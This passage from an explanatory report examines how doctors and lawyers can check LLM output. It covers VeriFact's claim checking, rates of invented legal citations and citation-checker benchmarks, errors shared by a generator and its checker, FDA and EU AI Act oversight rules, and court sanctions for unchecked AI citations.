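Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best direct evidence that a cue can help doctors who are given wrong LLM advice, though the true gain could be small.

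The overall score covers all six cases, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from catching errors. It also doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. Some of the benefit may have come from a general reminder to think, as with the randomly placed hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment. A third group with randomly coloured lights would have tested this.

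The light may also be less accurate in ordinary use. One of its three raters was GPT-5.1, the model that supplied the advice. In the trial, GPT-5.1 rated errors that researchers had inserted, but in practice it would rate its own, which it may be less likely to detect.

When an automatic checker marks a wrong statement green, the result could be worse than having no checker, because the doctor may review that statement less carefully. Suppose a doctor catches a third of wrong statements without a checker, but with one catches 90% of the errors it flags and only 10% of those it marks green. The table shows the result for 100 wrong statements.

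| | No light | Light flags 70 errors | Light flags 20 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged errors caught | – | 63 | 18 |
| Green errors caught | – | 3 | 8 |
| Total caught | 33 | 66 | 26 |

With these figures, the light does harm if it flags fewer than about 29 of the 100 errors. Even the better light leaves 34 errors uncaught, including 27 that it marked green. The trial's strict rule limits this danger by making green lights rare, but a vendor might loosen the rule because users would tire of seeing orange.

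People react differently to reassurance. In *Verified, not generated* (2026), university students used AI-written study materials that a teaching assistant had checked. After seeing the label that marked the materials as checked, one student stopped looking for mistakes and "relaxed and actually learned", while another became more critical. Relaxing was reasonable there because the students knew the person who did the checking. Approval from three LLMs looks much the same to a reader but may deserve less trust.

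### How VeriFact checks a summary

An automatic checker can examine every statement in a summary, which no busy doctor can do. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built one for text about hospital patients. It works in four steps:

1. An LLM splits the summary into claims, such as "The patient has a history of lung disease." The system can also use whole sentences.
2. It splits the patient's notes in the same way and stores the resulting facts in a searchable database.
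3. For each claim, it retrieves the most relevant facts by shared words and by meaning. The best versions retrieved 50.
4. An LLM compares the claim with those facts, labels it and gives a reason.

VeriFact labels a claim "Supported", "Not Supported" (contradicted or only partly supported) or "Not Addressed" (absent from the notes). In one example, a summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason a patient had a breathing tube. According to the notes, the tube was for a procedure, and VeriFact labelled the claim "Not Supported".

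To test the system, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements about 100 patients, with three clinicians judging each statement and others settling disagreements. The work took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per label. These are the results for summaries written by an LLM:

| | VeriFact's agreement with the settled labels | Clinicians' agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
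| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this task, based on a comparison that favours the software. They check VeriFact against a settled answer, but check clinicians against other clinicians, who also make mistakes. If two clinicians each matched the settled answer 92% of the time and erred independently, they would agree with each other only about 85% of the time. VeriFact therefore seems about as good as a clinician on whole sentences. On single claims, the same reasoning implies that clinicians match the settled answer about 94% of the time, well ahead of VeriFact.

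High agreement is also a poor measure of how many errors VeriFact caught, because most claims in these summaries were supported. The clinicians often disagreed with each other about problem claims, which matter most, so there is no very firm standard for judging a checker on them.

VeriFact checks only what a summary contains, so it would not detect that Doyle's penicillin allergy was missing. It also treats everything in the record as true. If it retrieved the old note about warfarin, it could mark the outdated entry as supported, even if it also retrieved the cardiologist's letter. VeriFact gives its LLM the date of each fact, but changing how the dates and facts appeared made little difference to its performance, so Chung and colleagues suspected that the LLM was insensitive to them.

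### Checking legal citations

In a legal study from Princeton, *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) first examined whether invented citations were disappearing as models improved. They gave eight generations of ChatGPT's default free models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked over 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or the name belonged to a different case.

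| Model | Invented citations |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% |
| Best GPT-4o version, 2024 | 1.23% |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | 6.57% |

If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one invented case at the GPT-4o rate and a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check. Liu and colleagues concluded that the problem would not go away on its own. Their results stop at November 2025, but Charlotin's later court counts suggest that the problem may now be easing.

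They then built LePhantomCite, a test for citation checkers. It has 1,300 short legal texts, most of them from real briefs filed before LLMs were in common use. The researchers planted errors in half of those excerpts. The best checker was GPT-5 with access to legal databases and web search. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, give its results by type of error:

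| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The name and citation belong to different cases | 97.1% |
| A real case does not support the statement | 84.0% |
| The quotation is not exact | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The checker also found more than ten citation errors in the original briefs that human lawyers had missed, but only 47.6% of its flags were right. About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite were wrong. If only 2% were wrong and the checker's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, roughly one flag in 19 would be right. A lawyer who still checked every flag would examine only about 31 of every 100 citations and would find most of the errors.

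Some of these failures come from a lack of access to sources rather than poor reasoning. US court opinions are in the public domain, but no free service has them all. CourtListener, the free database that the checker used, lacked 129 of the correct citations in the test. GPT-5 flagged 24.0% of these as false, and a weaker model, Qwen3.5, flagged 65.9%. Free databases also usually lack official page numbers, which explains the poor result for wrong pages. A person without a lawyer faces the same obstacles, while a law firm can pay for Westlaw or Lexis.

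CanLII, a free Canadian database, covers most of the country's court decisions but does not allow automated agents to use it. Unrestricted web search is a poor substitute. *CaseFacts* (2026) found that it made models worse at checking legal claims because they retrieved unreliable material.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

A checker's verdict is also an AI output, so someone has to decide whether to trust it. A checker helps most when it and the original tool make different mistakes. Suppose a tool gets 2% of statements wrong and a checker catches 83% of those errors, whatever their cause. About one statement in 300 would then be wrong and unflagged. If the checker instead missed half the tool's errors because the same thing misled both, and caught 83% of the rest, the figure would be about one in 85.

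Using the same model to write and check text makes shared errors more likely. In the VeriFact study, one LLM wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims, with different instructions for each task. The one-sided LLM explanations in Irons and colleagues' experiment were an extreme case.

A model from another company may have different weaknesses, but it will still check against the same source material as the original tool. If scanning software misread the Lindqvist liability cap as $20 million, every model given the scanned text would confirm the wrong figure, and approval from three models would be no better evidence than approval from one. The same problem arises with an old drug list if the search never finds the letter that replaced it.

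Tests with planted errors can't reveal this problem well, because the tool didn't make those errors. *Is this Citation on Point?* found that 14 models caught 93% to 100% of the wrong legal authorities that researchers had substituted for the right ones. This shows that models can spot an unsuitable case, but they may be less likely to reject one that a similar model chose because it looked suitable. A hospital or firm should therefore test a checker on mistakes that its own tool has made.

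Fixed tests, such as looking up a case or searching for an exact quotation, do not rely on another model's judgement. Software can also check that a figure in a statement appears in the cited passage. If the report gives the cap as $20 million and clause 9 contains only $2 million, this test will catch the error however convincing the sentence is.

Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) extended this idea to medical summaries in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, with rules for numbers, negation and dates. On 3,786 claims, their checker had a precision of 0.89 (the share of its positive verdicts that were right) and a recall of 0.82. Its errors show that rules can also fail when they have to interpret ordinary prose. The checker also uses cosine similarity, which handles negation and changed numbers badly.

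Fixed tests can't check what a passage means or whether a later document overrides it. "Either side may leave on 90 days' notice" would pass the quotation test and the figure test against the original Lindqvist agreement, even though the second amendment changed the period to 180 days. Exact matching also fails if the scanned text contains errors, so the lawyer needs a link to the image of the page. A tool should show which test a statement passed, such as "figure found in clause 9", rather than just marking it as verified.

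## Who has a duty to check

Even with an automatic checker, a person is still accountable for the treatment or legal advice. In medicine, the main rules on checking AI output apply to the companies that make the software, while in law they apply to the lawyers who use it.

### The FDA's test for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016, Congress exempted software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four conditions:

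1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The fourth condition rewards verifiability, because a maker that lets doctors check the software's reasons can avoid device regulation.

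The current interpretation is the FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January. It replaced a version from three weeks earlier, which had replaced one from 2022. The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by stating who the software is for, identifying the information it needs, and describing in plain language how they developed and tested it. It also recommends that each output show the relevant facts about the patient and anything unknown, such as missing or corrupted data, and that makers put the information that matters most to the decision first, to avoid overloading the reader.

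The FDA warns that automation bias increases when doctors must act urgently. Software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the fourth condition, even if it shows its sources well. The National Law Review points out that "time-critical" could describe many healthcare settings.

The tool that wrote Margaret Doyle's history might qualify for the exemption, because the FDA lists patient summaries among the functions that can meet the third condition. But a maker that sells such a tool for emergency departments has a weaker case than one that sells it for planned admissions, even if both tools write the same history.

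The fourth condition concerns what the software allows doctors to do, and it does not require makers to show that doctors catch its errors. The physicians who were misled in Qazi and colleagues' first trial could have checked the advice against reference sources. A stronger test would require makers to plant errors and report how many of them doctors caught.

The FDA's guidance places no duty on the doctor. If Doyle's doctor missed an error and Doyle sued, a court would ordinarily decide under negligence law whether the doctor had taken reasonable care.

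### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. "As appropriate and proportionate", makers must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do
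- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override the output
- stop the system.

Awareness is probably the weakest of these protections, because general warnings and training did little to prevent overreliance in experiments. Article 14 requires people to verify individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. Two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

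In medicine, Article 14 will cover most AI that counts as a medical device. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, only a narrow group of devices that makers may certify without an outside assessor could fall outside it. Whether Doyle's tool is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. The coverage could change under a Commission proposal, described by the law firm Osborne Clarke, that would stop applying the high-risk requirements directly to medical devices. Lawmakers left a similar change out of the 2026 amendments.

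For legal work, the high-risk category covers AI that helps courts research or interpret facts and law. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page lists software for drafting judgments as an example. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas (2026), draft guidelines from May 2026 exclude lawyers' own tools because lawyers do not act on behalf of a court. An assistant like the one Worledge and colleagues tested for default judgments would therefore probably be high-risk if a European court used it, but the tool that wrote the Lindqvist report would not.

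None of these makers has to comply yet. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for court tools and other listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

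In US federal civil cases, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that its legal arguments have a basis in law and its factual claims have evidence behind them. This must be true to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Courts can penalise lawyers, law firms and clients for breaches.

The lawyer's general duty of competence applies to the Lindqvist report. Rule 11 does not apply, because the report goes to a client and not to a court. In Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) advised that lawyers must verify AI output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is not binding, since each state sets its own binding rules.

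In one of the ABA's examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if the lawyer has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. This is sensible for a large collection, but a small test is weak evidence. If a tool makes no mistakes on 20 contracts, the lawyer can be 95% confident only that it errs on fewer than about 14% of similar contracts. When a purchase depends on a single agreement, such a test is a poor substitute for reading the important clauses.

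English lawyers have a more definite duty to check legal research. In *Ayinde*, decided in June 2025, the High Court considered two cases together. In the first, a trainee barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against a London council. In the second, a claim for £89 million against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI.

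The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official law reports or established legal databases, before advising a client or addressing a court. The same duty applies to a lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research. The judges referred the lawyers to their regulators. They also held that guidance alone was not enough, and called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make sure lawyers comply.

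### When several lawyers share a filing

US lawyers who appear in a court outside their home state often need a local lawyer to work with them and sign the filings. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers on one such team had broken the rules of professional conduct after their brief cited authorities that AI had invented. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local lawyer, said that he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

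The late delivery may have spared him a fine, but it did not excuse the breach. It makes sense to hold each lawyer fully responsible for checking, because if they could divide the duty, each could assume that another had checked, and the filing might go in unchecked, as both sides' filings did in Mississippi. The penalty can still reflect who caused the errors and how each lawyer behaved.

Other courts have also penalized lawyers on the same case differently. In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers who had signed filings with invented authorities had violated Rule 11, but released one of them from further sanctions. Local lawyers can face sanctions too. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case in which a local lawyer ignored a warning to take a meaningful part in the work. The court ordered that lawyer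 to pay 15% of the other side's costs for the briefing, more than $14,000, and the out-of-state lawyers to pay the rest.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a second Delaware case, in which a partner used an AI search tool to help draft the arguments in a brief and left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The partner, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, signed the brief. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will wrote that lawyers cannot delegate the duty of reasonable inquiry to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program.

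After the other side exposed the errors, the partner filed a corrected brief that removed the false quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. It still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, a real case, for a principle that appears nowhere in it. In November, the court ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not penalise his firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026). Under the court's rules, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional.

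### Who should pay for the maker's errors

These rules suggest an argument about how companies should design AI tools:

1. Professionals answer for their work.
2. People can fairly answer only for what they can check.
3. Tools for professional work should therefore make checking possible.

The second premise is too strong. Doctors reasonably act on blood tests they cannot repeat themselves, because other people have tested the laboratory's methods. The argument works better if it requires either that the user can check the output or that someone independent has tested the tool well enough for the user to depend on it. The FDA's rules offer roughly this choice, since software that doctors cannot review can still reach the market as a regulated device. No regulator tests the Lindqvist tool, so the lawyer's ability to check its output matters more.

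Checking must also be possible in the time available. Doyle's doctor has access to all 412 notes, but it would be unfair to blame the doctor for not reading them all during a busy shift.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how such blame arises. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle a situation they did not understand.

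On this view, a duty to check shifts the burden of a maker's errors to the user, who has to spend time looking for them and is blamed for any that are missed. The court cases give this objection some support. The American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes *Ader*, in which both the lawyers and their clients had to compensate the other side for false AI citations. Rule 11 does not give a court comparable power over a software company that has no part in the lawsuit.

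Doyle's doctor is a better example of a moral crumple zone than the lawyers who filed invented cases. The lawyers are poor examples because they had full control over the filing and could have looked up each case in a minute or two. But if a hospital buys the tool to save time and then gives each doctor more patients, a doctor who misses the penicillin allergy takes the blame for both the tool's omission and the hospital's staffing decision.

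Defenders of the duty reply that only the user knows the case and what is at stake. Clause 14.2 matters so much because the lawyer's client plans to buy the company, and the maker of the Lindqvist tool does not know about that plan. Unlike the maker of the clinical tool, Doyle's doctor can ask her about allergies.

This is a good reason for the user to make the final check, but it doesn't mean the user should bear all the responsibility for errors. A maker can find faults that recur across thousands of files, such as a search that ranks old drug lists above new ones, and correct them once. If 5,000 lawyers each spend ten minutes a week checking for the same fault, that adds up to over 800 hours a week. It would be fairer to hold makers responsible for recurring faults, employers for the time they allow for checking, and professionals for the checks they could reasonably have made.

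### How much checking is enough

None of these rules specifies how much checking is required. Flexible terms such as "reasonable" and "proportionate" let people check more when an error would be more serious. But a lawyer may learn what was reasonable only after something has gone wrong, when the missed check looks obvious.

Judges have come close to requiring a check of every citation in court filings. In *Dorsey v. Jones*, another Delaware case, Wright (2025) ordered that filings prepared with generative AI include a certificate. The certificate had to name the tool, identify the text it generated, and confirm that a person had checked that each authority was accurate and supported the point. There is no equally definite standard for a line in a contract report or a patient's history.

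Under the *Dorsey* order, someone has to read the source and decide whether it supports the statement, so a link alone would not be enough. The brief's citation of *Perconti* could have had a working link and still been wrong. Links to a patient's notes could supply some of the information the FDA recommends, but not the description of how the maker developed and tested the software.

Courts may also want evidence that a check took place. Will ordered the partner to explain who had entered the prompts, which tools the firm had used to verify the citations, and whether any lawyer had checked the cited text. Review software could help answer such questions by recording which passages a reader opened and for how long. That record might show that Doyle's doctor had only four minutes for 412 notes, but a hospital could also use it to blame the doctor for not opening the letter about penicillin.
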